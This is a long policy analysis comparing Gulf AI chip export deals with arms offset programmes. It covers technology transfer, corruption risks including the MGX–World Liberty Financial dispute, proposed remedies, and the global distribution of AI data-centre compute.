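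The later link is much better documented. Abu Dhabi created MGX in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, came from Mubadala, according to Bloomberg Law's *Abu Dhabi Targets $100 Billion AUM for AI Investment Firm* (2024). In 2017, Mubadala put him in charge of the division that held its stakes in two American chip companies, GlobalFoundries and AMD.

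Abu Dhabi may thus have learned more from its offset programme about making deals than about making weapons. Officials who spent years negotiating joint ventures with foreign companies would have found that experience useful at an investment fund. But the offset programme was one of several origins of MGX. Abu Dhabi had owned another large investment company since 1984, and oil paid for most of what these funds bought.

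### What shares in American companies teach

Mubadala's investment in GlobalFoundries gives some idea of what MGX can expect to learn from its shares in AI companies. Mubadala's money helped make GlobalFoundries one of the world's largest chip makers. The UAE Embassy says the company has made classified chips for the American military for over 15 years. But the factories the embassy mentions are in New York and Vermont, and an owner in Abu Dhabi has no right to see classified designs.

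Emirati ownership on this scale did not create a comparable chip industry at home. Tawazun has more recently agreed with Lockheed Martin to set up a UAE facility to design and assemble chiplets, small chips that work together in one package. A research centre at an Emirati university will train UAE nationals in the field. GlobalFoundries mainly manufactures chips that other companies design, so owning it was never an ideal way to learn chip design. Still, after many years of owning a major chip maker, the UAE is now seeking microelectronics training through an arms-offset body.

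MGX probably learns even less about the technology from its shares in AI companies. An investor with a small stake sees financial results and some business plans, which help it choose its next investment. It doesn't normally receive model weights, training code or the results of failed experiments. It might negotiate for a partnership or places for its own engineers, but those would be separate from the investment itself, which buys a share of the profits.

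### What a host learns

A host country learns most from the parts of a data centre that its own people run. G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, so its engineers will learn to supply power and cooling on a scale that few companies have attempted. They could sell that skill abroad. But the work is closer to building an airbase than to designing an aircraft, and it does not by itself teach anyone to train a model.

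When an American cloud company runs the chips, its engineers handle the software that divides work among the chips and recovers when some fail. Faults are frequent in a training run on tens of thousands of chips, and knowing how to keep the run going is some of the most valuable expertise in the industry. Customers keep their models secret from both the cloud company and the host. Local employees can still learn a great deal if they work on these systems, and they may later take their skills to an Emirati firm. But a finished data centre needs few permanent staff for its cost, and the announced chip terms don't require the American companies to give Emiratis the jobs that would teach them the most.

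The buyer can learn more from chips that a local company operates, though these are the smaller share in both the UAE and Qatar. To run its chips, G42 has to schedule the work, find faults and decide what to train. It also has to let the US government monitor how it uses them. According to the UAE Embassy, G42 is testing a system that tracks every workload and gives American partners a live view of how it uses its chips. In an arms offset, the seller is supposed to pass information to the buyer, but here the buyer also passes information back as a condition of running the chips itself.

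### Models trained in the Gulf

Emirati institutions had trained large models well before the first chips arrived under the 2025 agreement. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. It trained the model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. The same year a G42 company, the UAE's AI university and the American chip company Cerebras trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a machine in California. The institutions could therefore learn to train models on computers they rented or owned abroad.

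Later models include both adaptations of foreign models and original work. In 2025 the AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university also trained a 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, from scratch. In Saudi Arabia, the state data authority developed a family of Arabic models called ALLaM. It trained some versions from scratch and built others from the weights of Meta's Llama 2. Humain took over the work and in 2025 launched a chat service based on ALLaM.

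By the five steps, the UAE has gone beyond adapting other people's models, and Saudi Arabia is not far behind. Neither has trained a model that ranks with the world's best in 2026. The Gulf models have been most distinctive in Arabic, which American companies had given less attention. Confer found that arms producers did best in a similarly specialised role.

More chips will help, but a rough calculation suggests that they won't be the only constraint. Training a model like Falcon takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in its training data. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens:

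6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

If G42's 35,000 approved GB300 chips each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they could repeat Falcon's training in about 30 hours. A three-month run would use about 70 times as much computation. Leading American companies also use far more computation than Falcon needed, so G42 would not catch up just by running its chips for longer. But it could run many more experiments than Emirati researchers could in 2023. How much it learned would depend on its absorptive capacity, meaning whether it had people with good ideas to test and the experience to understand the results.

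### A rival or a dependent customer

Some Americans worry that hosting will create a competitor, and South Korea's aircraft industry is a precedent. Lockheed Martin helped to develop South Korea's T-50, and in 2022 Poland, which already flew Lockheed's F-16, ordered 48 of the T-50's combat version. AI know-how could spread faster, since researchers change jobs easily and anyone can start from a downloadable model. The Gulf states also have money and energy, which most would-be competitors lack. If Washington later stopped chip exports, local engineers would keep what they had already learned.

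The opposite view is that hosting makes the Gulf more dependent on the United States. A data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, and its engineers write their software for Nvidia's tools. In a comment on the UAE Embassy's website, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute predicts that the Gulf's AI systems will be "commercially and technically aligned with American firms". The Emirati ambassador says, "We are not hedging." Such dependence would worry an arms planner. One analyst cited by Saab feared that imported military networks might contain a hidden switch that let the supplier turn them off. An AI chip supplier wouldn't need such a switch, because it could stop sending replacements.

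The evidence for dependence is stronger for chips. Nothing in the Emirati record suggests that the country could soon design and manufacture a substitute for Nvidia's products, and the chiplet facility is a very early step. Competition is more likely in models and cloud services, especially in Arabic and in countries that American companies serve badly. K2 Think's use of a Chinese model also shows that buyers who rely on American chips won't necessarily choose American software. A Gulf company could end up much like the makers of South Korea's KF-21, a fighter that competes with American ones but cannot fly without an American-designed engine.

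## Corruption and political favours

A country that needs new American chips every few years has a lasting reason to please the officials who license them. Arms companies have long had the same reason to please the officials who buy weapons, and offsets give them unusual ways of doing so. Goodman uses Transparency International's definition of corruption, "abuse of entrusted power for private gain", which covers bribery but also conflicts of interest and rewards for political allies, some of which are legal.

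### Why offsets attract corruption

A company that wants to bribe an official has to get the money out of its accounts without alarming its auditors, and an offset gives it a respectable reason to pay a local business. Goodman quotes a lawyer who advised American arms firms on such deals, and whose examples show how easily a favour can pass for development. In one African country, a client agreed to help pay for a tourist hotel, and the government offered five dollars of offset credit for each dollar spent. The company building the hotel belonged to the spouse of the country's leader. In a Gulf state, a scholarship programme for gifted science pupils admitted only the children of senior defence officials. The lawyer named neither the clients nor the countries, so outsiders can't check these stories.

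Offsets are also hard to value. A half-built industrial park or a training course has no obvious market price, and a multiplier can hide a generous estimate. An official can therefore reward a company by accepting a high valuation. This may have happened in South Africa's 1999 arms package, where one $6.6 million investment earned credit at roughly 200 times its value.

Officials have more freedom in choosing offset projects than in choosing weapons, because engineers can test whether a radar meets its specification, but an indirect offset can be almost anything. Officials can use that freedom for political favours without anyone taking a bribe. During Poland's talks over the F-16, the offices of the president and the prime minister pressed for their favourite projects and for benefits to their own political districts.

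Brokers add a further risk. An arms company that has to invest in hotels or fish farms rarely knows the local businesses, so it hires a broker who does. Brokers often earn their commission only if the sale goes through, which gives them a reason to pay bribes that the company can later deny knowing about. Some have worked for the arms company and the purchasing government at the same time. Transparency International's British branch devoted a separate report to the problem, Fish and Man's *Licence to bribe?* (2016).

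The same branch had argued in *Defence Offsets* (2010) that offsets restrict competition and make the firms that receive them less efficient. A local firm that wins work through its connections has little need to do it well. Corruption can therefore help explain the poor economic record of offsets, though many honest projects have failed too.

Nobody knows how common corrupt offsets are, but many countries lack rules that would make them harder to arrange. Transparency International assessed 86 countries in 2020 and found that 53% had no law or policy on offset contracts and 59% required no background checks on them.

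### How the cases ended

Austria agreed in 2003 to buy Eurofighters from a group of companies that included what is now Airbus. The final deal was for 15 aircraft at about €1.5 billion. In 2017 the Austrian defence ministry accused the sellers of secretly charging 10% of the price for offsets. The sellers denied this, and an Austrian court dismissed the fraud case in 2020, while a bribery investigation continued. A 10% charge is within the usual range for offsets, so the amount alone did not indicate corruption.

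In 2018 Airbus paid German authorities about €81 million for failing to supervise payments connected with the Austrian sale, though Munich prosecutors did not establish bribery. In 2020 it paid $3.9 billion to France, Britain and the United States to settle corruption allegations in many countries, and Goodman counts the Austrian sale among those allegations. None of these proceedings established that the offsets themselves were bribes.

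The Portuguese case concerned two German submarines. Prosecutors alleged that companies had inflated the value of the offsets and cost taxpayers €34 million, but a Lisbon court acquitted all ten defendants in 2014. Prosecutors also looked into whether the sellers had used a British broker to direct offset money to the party of the defence minister who negotiated the purchase. They dropped that case, partly because a key piece of evidence had disappeared. In 2011, a Munich court did convict two former managers of Ferrostaal, one of the German sellers, of bribing officials to win submarine orders in Portugal and Greece, but those convictions did not prove that the offsets were corrupt.

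| Case | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eurofighters for Austria | Bribery and hidden offset charges | Settlements by Airbus; fraud case thrown out |
| Submarines for Portugal | Inflated offsets; money for a political party | Acquittals; party-funding case dropped; two German convictions for bribery |
| BAE's sales in several countries | Bribes to officials in buying countries | Guilty plea in 2010 to conspiring to make false statements about its anti-bribery programme; $400 million fine |
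| F-35s for South Korea | Officials made false claims to the defence minister about offsets | Confirmed by a 2019 audit; small financial penalties |
| AgustaWestland helicopters for India | Brokers used fictitious offset projects to hide bribes | Indian case still open in 2024 |

The lack of convictions specifically for corrupt offsets may mean that the allegations were wrong or that the evidence was too hard to get. Former FBI officials told Goodman that foreign bribery cases in international trade are extremely difficult to investigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security told him that it does not review its offset data for corruption. It is fair to call offsets vulnerable to corruption, but the court record doesn't support treating any particular offset as corrupt.

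### Offsets as patronage

Offsets can also help rulers keep their supporters loyal. Marshall (2012), in *The New Politics of Patronage*, studied how four Arab governments distributed them. The government pays an inflated price for a weapon, and the arms company spends the extra money on a local business that the government favours. This public money now looks like a foreign company's investment in a promising partner, so the ruler can subsidise an ally without having to defend the subsidy.

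Marshall found that who received offsets depended on whose support the rulers needed. Offsets went to factories owned by the armed forces in Egypt and Jordan, and to powerful merchant families in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Alirezas, a Saudi family, were partners in at least two of the eleven projects that came from a single British arms deal, and in a later French one. Eight of the ten most powerful business families in Abu Dhabi had shares or board seats in companies that offsets had created or financed, with an average of almost four such companies each.

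These patterns are weaker evidence of favouritism than they seem. The same families own much of the private economy in the Gulf, so a foreign company looking for a capable partner would probably have approached them anyway. A better test would compare these families' share of offset projects with their share of other foreign investments. Marshall is more persuasive on how offsets conceal a subsidy, since Emirati officials complained that sellers hid the cost in the price. Goodman's report reaches similar conclusions about the UAE, but Marshall contributed to it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

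According to Marshall, arms companies with offset obligations provided some or all of the original capital of Mubadala, one of MGX's founders. Official accounts are vaguer. If Marshall is right, some of the money that arms companies paid to win favour in Abu Dhabi helped to build a fund that now needs decisions from the US government.

In 2017 the news site The Intercept reported, citing leaked emails, that about $20 million from the UAE's offset programme had gone through an Emirati research centre to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute has favoured closer ties with the Gulf and has since written about the chip deals. Readers of its work would want to know about the reported payment, though it doesn't show that the institute changed its views.

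### When the seller's government sets the terms

With chips, the decision worth paying for is an American licence or, since July 2026, a place on the list of recipients in the UAE that don't need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security must approve each recipient on that list by name, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains, so adding one company can be worth a great deal. In the earlier invented example, each $2 billion batch of chips was worth $332 million to the buyer after the matching investment. A favour worth a tenth of that $332 million would be a good bargain if it secured the licence.

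A fund can do an official a favour by overpaying for an investment, without paying the official directly. Suppose a foreign fund owes $1 billion of American investment. It puts $950 million into ordinary data centres and $50 million into a quarter of a small technology start-up that belongs to a licensing official's brother. If an independent investor would have paid only $20 million for that stake, the other $30 million is a gift. It makes up 3% of the total and appears in the accounts as an investment, and both governments can count it as a success. A start-up has no reliable market price, so an auditor would have trouble proving that the fund had overpaid.

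The role of brokers would change too. A large fund hardly needs an introduction to American business, but it may pay outside managers to invest its money. A 2% annual fee on $1 billion is $20 million. Choosing a manager with friends in the government could therefore be a favour, even if every dollar went into a sound data centre.

American officials have more control over where the money goes in some deals than in others. Emirati investors choose their own projects, so officials can't directly send the money to a political ally, though an investor may guess which projects would please officials. Under the Japanese agreement, the president selects the projects. This power is closer to that of an offset authority, and it would make it easy to favour a particular company or a politically useful state.

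Concern about businesses close to officials' families extends beyond foreign investors. In November 2026 Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to four companies as part of an inquiry into 1789 Capital, an investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., according to *House Dem targets 4 companies in probe into Trump Jr-linked 1789 Capital* (Nitzberg, 2026). The inquiry is at an early stage, and his letters are not evidence of wrongdoing.

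Unlike many arms buyers, the United States also has independent courts, an independent press and public financial disclosures by its presidents. Those disclosures have supplied some of the figures in the dispute over MGX.

### MGX and World Liberty Financial

World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family, issues the stablecoin USD1, a digital token that it promises to exchange for one dollar. MGX used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The choice of currency benefited World Liberty, because a stablecoin issuer holds a dollar in reserve for each token and can earn interest on it. At an assumed rate of 4%, a $2 billion reserve would earn $80 million a year before costs, for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. The deal also gave the newly launched USD1 a very large customer.

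A separate transaction gave Emirati investors a direct stake in World Liberty. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) describes a reported $500 million investment, backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, for 49% of the company. Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs both G42 and MGX. Center for American Progress' *How Trump's $500 Million UAE Crypto Deal Trades U.S. National Security* (2026) dates the purchase to the days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. The US and UAE announced their chip agreement that May.

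In one sentence of its 17 pages, the July 2026 rule committed the Bureau of Industry and Security to "favorably review" applications to send chips and servers to the UAE in which MGX was involved. This is weaker than the exemption G42 received, because a licence is still required and the bureau can refuse it. But the rule singled out MGX by name, and an official who refused such an application would be departing from published policy.

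Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision "corrupt". ChinaTechNews reports that she based the charge on both the 49% stake and the stablecoin. Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she said he had made $263 million in connection with the stake, out of $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency ventures in one year. She also warned that sensitive technology could reach China, and wanted both the commerce secretary and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, to testify. The previous month, Senate Democrats had alleged that the UAE received a series of favourable decisions after its investments, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026).

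The Commerce Department had justified the rule by citing the UAE's military cooperation. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, saying that the president's assets are in a trust that his children manage. World Liberty has said that Trump took no part in the sale of the stake. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump defended keeping his own interest in the company.

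No public evidence shows that anyone exchanged chips for either transaction. ChinaTechNews points out that nothing in the rule suggests that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty influenced it, but an improper motive would be unlikely to appear in a regulation. To prove an exchange, investigators would need evidence such as a message, a witness or a change in an official's position that the security arguments can't explain.

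The Emirati investment came before the favourable decisions, which is consistent with its having bought them but doesn't prove that it did. American companies wanted to sell chips to the UAE regardless, and Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day. Qatar later obtained many more chips. These comparisons suggest that the administration might have approved the Emirati exports anyway, but they aren't conclusive, because the Trump family's property business has licensing deals in Saudi Arabia and Qatar too.

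Neither transaction looks like part of the investment match. The reported World Liberty stake predates the agreement, and the Binance deal was not an investment in an American data centre. The opportunity for favours comes from the government's power over licences, which it would have without any match. Matching may still make the problem worse, because it makes asking a foreign fund about its recent American investments a normal part of an official's job in licensing talks.

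A conflict of interest can exist even if nobody made a corrupt bargain. The president has a financial interest in a company that has reportedly taken money from a foreign official, and that official's other companies need decisions from the president's administration. The main federal criminal law on conflicts of interest doesn't apply to the president. The Constitution forbids federal officeholders to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court has never decided how this ban applies to a president's businesses. It dismissed the cases from Trump's first term as moot after he left office.

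So far the inquiries have come mainly from Democrats in Congress. On 18 November 2026, Oversight Democrats (2026) told Donald Trump Jr., a co-founder of World Liberty, to preserve his records and said they would pursue the matter in the next Congress. Four House Democrats have also asked two financial regulators to investigate the company and delay its application for a bank charter, with answers due by 18 December, according to CoinLab's *House Democrats urge OCC to hold World Liberty's bank charter* (2026).

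These are requests and allegations by political opponents, not findings. They may soon carry more weight because Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Raw Story's *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble* (2026). A committee's majority can usually subpoena documents and witnesses, which the minority can't do alone.

### Which remedies would help

Publishing the terms of a deal is the simplest remedy. Of the 14 countries that Goodman reviewed, only Australia and Poland published more than basic details of their offsets. Australia names the local partners and gives the planned value. Its plan for one helicopter contract showed that 11 local companies could receive $296 million of the $465.3 million total. For the UAE deal, Washington could publish the match ratio, the rules for credit and the owner of each company that receives matched money. Companies might object,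 as arms firms did when the Bureau of Industry and Security published offset totals by country. An arms firm can argue that disclosure helps its competitors, but that argument is weaker for a sovereign fund that announces its investments in press releases.

A fixed formula for crediting investment would leave officials fewer decisions to sell. For example, each dollar spent on building a new American data centre could earn credit that releases a dollar's worth of chips, so no official would have to judge whether an investment was impressive enough. Security is harder to reduce to a formula, because officials must be able to stop a shipment when they learn something worrying about the buyer. A sensible compromise would fix the investment terms in advance and keep case-by-case judgement for security.

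American policy has been moving towards more discretion. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. A presumption of denial is crude, but it leaves less room for favours. Publishing the rules doesn't fully prevent favours, since a published rule contained the promise to MGX. A formula reduces favouritism only if it applies to every company that meets the same conditions.

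Neither of these remedies would have revealed the World Liberty stake, because neither government described it as part of the chip deal. Disclosure by the applicant might have revealed it. Arms exporters already have to tell the State Department about certain political contributions, fees and commissions connected with their sales, but the system works poorly. In a 2021 survey by an industry advisory group, 30% of companies had no documented process for deciding what to submit.

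In July 2026 the State Department proposed raising the reporting thresholds and accepting a single annual report, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). That might improve the quality of the reports, but smaller payments would go unreported. Goodman instead wants to strengthen the disclosures and extend them explicitly to contributions made through offsets.

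The government could require applicants for chip export licences to name their brokers and outside fund managers, and to list any recent dealings between their owners and the businesses of senior officials or their families. This remedy best fits the MGX case because licensing staff would have known about both transactions before they reviewed an application, and Congress could have learned of them without waiting for leaks. A president could still approve the export, but the public could judge the decision with the relevant facts.

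Outside auditors can check what disclosure forms leave out. Their most promising way to catch an overpriced stake in an official's family business is to compare the price of the matched investment with an independent valuation. Goodman recommends that the Government Accountability Office examine past offsets, and it could do the same for chip deals. Such audits may have limited effect, however. When South Korea bought the F-35, its auditors found that officials had made false claims about the offsets, but the details remained classified, the penalties were small and the country had already bought the aircraft.

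## Where frontier AI capability would end up

American officials say they require matching investment partly to help keep the most capable AI in the United States. Whether an Emirati fund's purchase of a share in a Texas data centre does so depends on what "in the United States" means and on what limits the pace of American data-centre construction. An audit can show that the fund paid a fair price, but not that the purchase had this effect.

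### Four meanings of location

The location of AI capability can mean where the chips are, who owns them, who can switch them off or inspect them, or who trains models on them. For a fighter aircraft, these questions mostly have one answer, since the air force that buys it also houses and flies it. AI chips are different because a company can use them from another country. Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the diffusion rule, that "you can dial in remotely".

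The answers differ for three kinds of data centre that the Gulf deals could produce:

| | American-run, in Qatar | G42-owned, in Abu Dhabi | Emirati-financed, in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Qatar | UAE | United States |
| Who owns the chips | An American cloud company | G42 | Probably an American cloud company |
| Who can stop or inspect them | The operator, Qatar and Washington | G42, the UAE and, in part, Washington | The operator and American authorities |
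| Who trains models on them | The cloud company's customers | G42 and its customers | An American AI company |

The Texas entry assumes that the fund buys a share of the building or its developer, while other companies own and use the chips. At a similar site in New Mexico, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the world's AI compute from satellite images, permits and company accounts. Its *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

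Control is the most divided of the four. Qatar could cut the electricity to an American-run data centre or send in the police. The American operator's head office could lock out a customer, and Washington could order it to do so. Washington has less power over G42, which lets American partners monitor how it uses its chips but hasn't given them a way to shut the chips off. There, Washington could only withhold the next shipment.

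Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where AI companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies occupy only one position. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither hosting the headquarters nor hosting the work is enough to give a government control.

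Regulators are also interested in technology that verifies a chip's location (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). This technology might reveal that a chip has moved from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen, but not that an engineer in Shenzhen was using a chip still in Abu Dhabi.

Chinese companies have used chips abroad in this way for years. In January 2025, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had unrestricted access to chips outside China through cloud companies, and that developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data centres in Malaysia. As late as April 2026, American export controls generally permitted Chinese customers to rent such chips, according to Epoch AI. Under the interim rule of November 2026, advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing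 power to Chinese companies. The rule therefore regulates who uses the chips, which the older controls on shipments mostly did not.

Who gains frontier capability depends mostly on who uses the chips. A company that trained a model in Qatar could copy the weights to Texas and delete the original, and its researchers would take their knowledge home, so an American-run data centre in Qatar adds mainly to American capability. G42's chips add mainly to Emirati capability, under American supervision. In Texas, the AI company that uses the chips gains the capability, and the Emirati fund gets a financial return.

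The data centre's location still matters because someone who can enter the building has a better chance of stealing the model weights, and a host government can interrupt the computing in a dispute. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Gulf data centres as "deployment nodes" for American firms and warns that the United States becomes dependent on infrastructure it has placed abroad.

### How the world's AI compute is distributed

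According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself). That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American share seems to have been fairly stable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted large computing clusters instead of imports, put it at about 75% and China's at 15%.

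American companies also own a large part of the AI compute located abroad, though no source gives a full breakdown. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. That is roughly a third of the country's total, but Epoch AI's range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

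The numbers of chips in the Gulf deals are easier to compare with these data centres if one converts them into electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's data centre of that name in Memphis has the computing power of 1.112 million H100s and can supply its computing hardware with 946 megawatts. Its newer Nvidia chips each do roughly 2.4 times the work of an H100, so it must hold about 460,000 of them. That comes to about 2 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the server and network:

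200,000 chips × 2 kilowatts = 400 megawatts

300,000 chips × 2 kilowatts = 600 megawatts

Cooling would add perhaps 20% to 40% to the power needed. A data centre with 200,000 chips, the threshold in the withdrawn draft rule, would therefore be less than half the size of Colossus 2. Qatar's allocation through 2028 would need about two-thirds of Colossus 2's present power, and the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy in November 2025 would need only 70 megawatts.

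| Site | Power for computing, late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW by 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW by 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | 824 MW | Not in Epoch AI's top five |
| Abu Dhabi campus | First 200 MW built | 5,000 MW, no published date |
| Qatar, all approved chips | Approved in November 2026 | About 600 MW by the end of 2028 |

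The American figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and about four in five of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Abu Dhabi figures may include cooling. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin is the largest planned site Epoch AI tracks, at 2,263 megawatts, so the full Abu Dhabi campus would be about twice the size of anything under construction in America.

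Chip counts will become a less accurate measure of computing power as chips improve. By late 2028 the Stargate site in New Mexico should have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s on 1,750 megawatts, about two and a half times as much per watt as Colossus 2. The Commerce Department set Qatar's limit as a number of advanced chips, so Qatar may get far more computing power if most of them arrive near the end of the period. G42's limit in November 2025 was on total computing power, so later deliveries would not raise the total it allowed.

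### Gulf data centres and the Iran war

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the Abu Dhabi campus had its first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts. That is a fifth of the first phase and 4% of the full plan, and the UAE Embassy had expected 500 megawatts in 2026. We can't tell from a finished building how many chips are running inside it.

The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, has changed the plan for the remainder. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video identifying Stargate UAE, the campus's 1-gigawatt first phase, as a possible target. The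 site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

Four of Reuters' sources said the 5 gigawatts will now probably be spread across the UAE instead of filling a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase was to continue with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and the agency couldn't establish how the changes would affect cost or timing.

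Dispersal protects the data centres but makes them less useful for frontier training. A training run works best on chips with very fast connections to one another. Companies can train across several sites, but it is harder. Epoch AI links the growth of single sites to the training of more capable models, and the record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. A dispersed network would suit running finished models for customers, because that work can be spread across many separate machines.

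Electricity may also slow the project. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), the economist Josh You doubts that the Gulf would have reached 10% of the world's AI data centres even without the war, since the Gulf states produce only about 2% of the world's economic output. The article also cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

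The Carnegie Endowment is more optimistic about the UAE, ranking it and the United States as the most competitive places to build. Its model gives most weight to how soon a data centre can start operating and much less to the price of power. The two assessments are compatible, because a site with expensive electricity this year may be worth more than one with cheap electricity in three years. The UAE's high ranking would be harder to justify if the new defences caused long delays.

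### The argument for matching, premise by premise

Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises the technology company Cisco, has put the case for the Gulf partnerships in a remark that the UAE Embassy quotes. He doesn't know how the United States would win the AI race without partners who have capital and energy and will "reinvest dollar for dollar" in American construction. Cisco is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, so McGurk has an interest in the project. Spelled out, the argument is roughly:

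1. For each dollar of chips or data centre in the Gulf, Gulf investors put a dollar into American data centres.
2. They would not have invested that dollar in America otherwise.
3. A shortage of money is what limits American construction.
4. More compute in the United States means more frontier capability there.
5. Exports to the Gulf therefore leave the frontier in the United States.

Only the UAE has clearly agreed to match its spending at home with investment in America. If it matched only what it spends on chips, dollar for dollar, the money would pay for less computing capacity in America than the UAE gets at home.

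The named Emirati deals suggest that probably less than half of the matched money is additional. Some of the matched money also goes to companies that can spend it anywhere. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing taking part in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. OpenAI could use that money to rent chips in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

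### What limits American construction

The argument depends most on the claim that money is the limit, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly against that claim. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. A full matching investment for 500,000 Emirati chips a year would be about $20 billion, or 3% of that sum. All Gulf investment in AI comes to tens of billions of dollars a year, according to You, who calls it "significant, but not critical".

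However, money could become scarcer. Epoch AI calculated in June that the five big cloud companies' capital spending was about to exceed the cash from their operations, which means they would have to draw on savings or borrow. In an August case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists both findings, which are compatible because companies of this size can still borrow. A smaller developer with weak credit may depend on a Gulf investor. The matching investment is most likely to add capacity if it goes to such a developer and pays for construction.

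Electricity and permits are more serious constraints. The Carnegie Endowment reports that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build data centres in the United States. It estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At Colossus 2's cost of about $38 million per megawatt, that is about 13% of the construction cost. A foreign fund would have to offer very cheap capital to offset a one-year wait for a grid connection.

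Even a well-funded company may have to work around these limits. To power its Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee, xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner.

Chips are scarce as well. In November 2026 demand still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), even though the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on the supply of advanced processors, memory and packaging. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) adds that the Iran war threatened the supply of industrial materials that chipmakers need. But You thought chipmakers were profitable enough to outbid other users of gas and helium.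 New chip factories take years to build, so more money for data centres in 2026 mainly means more bidders for the same chips.

Power, permits and chips all appear to limit construction more than money does, so an extra dollar of Gulf investment will often pay for a site or a delivery slot that an American investor would otherwise have bought. No source measures exactly how much each shortage matters, and it varies by site. One company may have chips on order but no grid connection, while another has a powered building and is waiting for chips.

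### Whether more American compute means more capability

The last premise is only partly true. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that frontier AI companies use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest runs smaller models and other companies' products, such as recommendation systems. A new data centre in Texas adds to frontier capability only if a company like OpenAI or Anthropic uses it, or if it frees other chips for one.

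The premise may become more accurate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total, and Epoch AI expects the leading companies to hold a much larger share of that total within a few years. They would then have less room to grow by taking over other users' chips, so their growth would depend more on the total supply.

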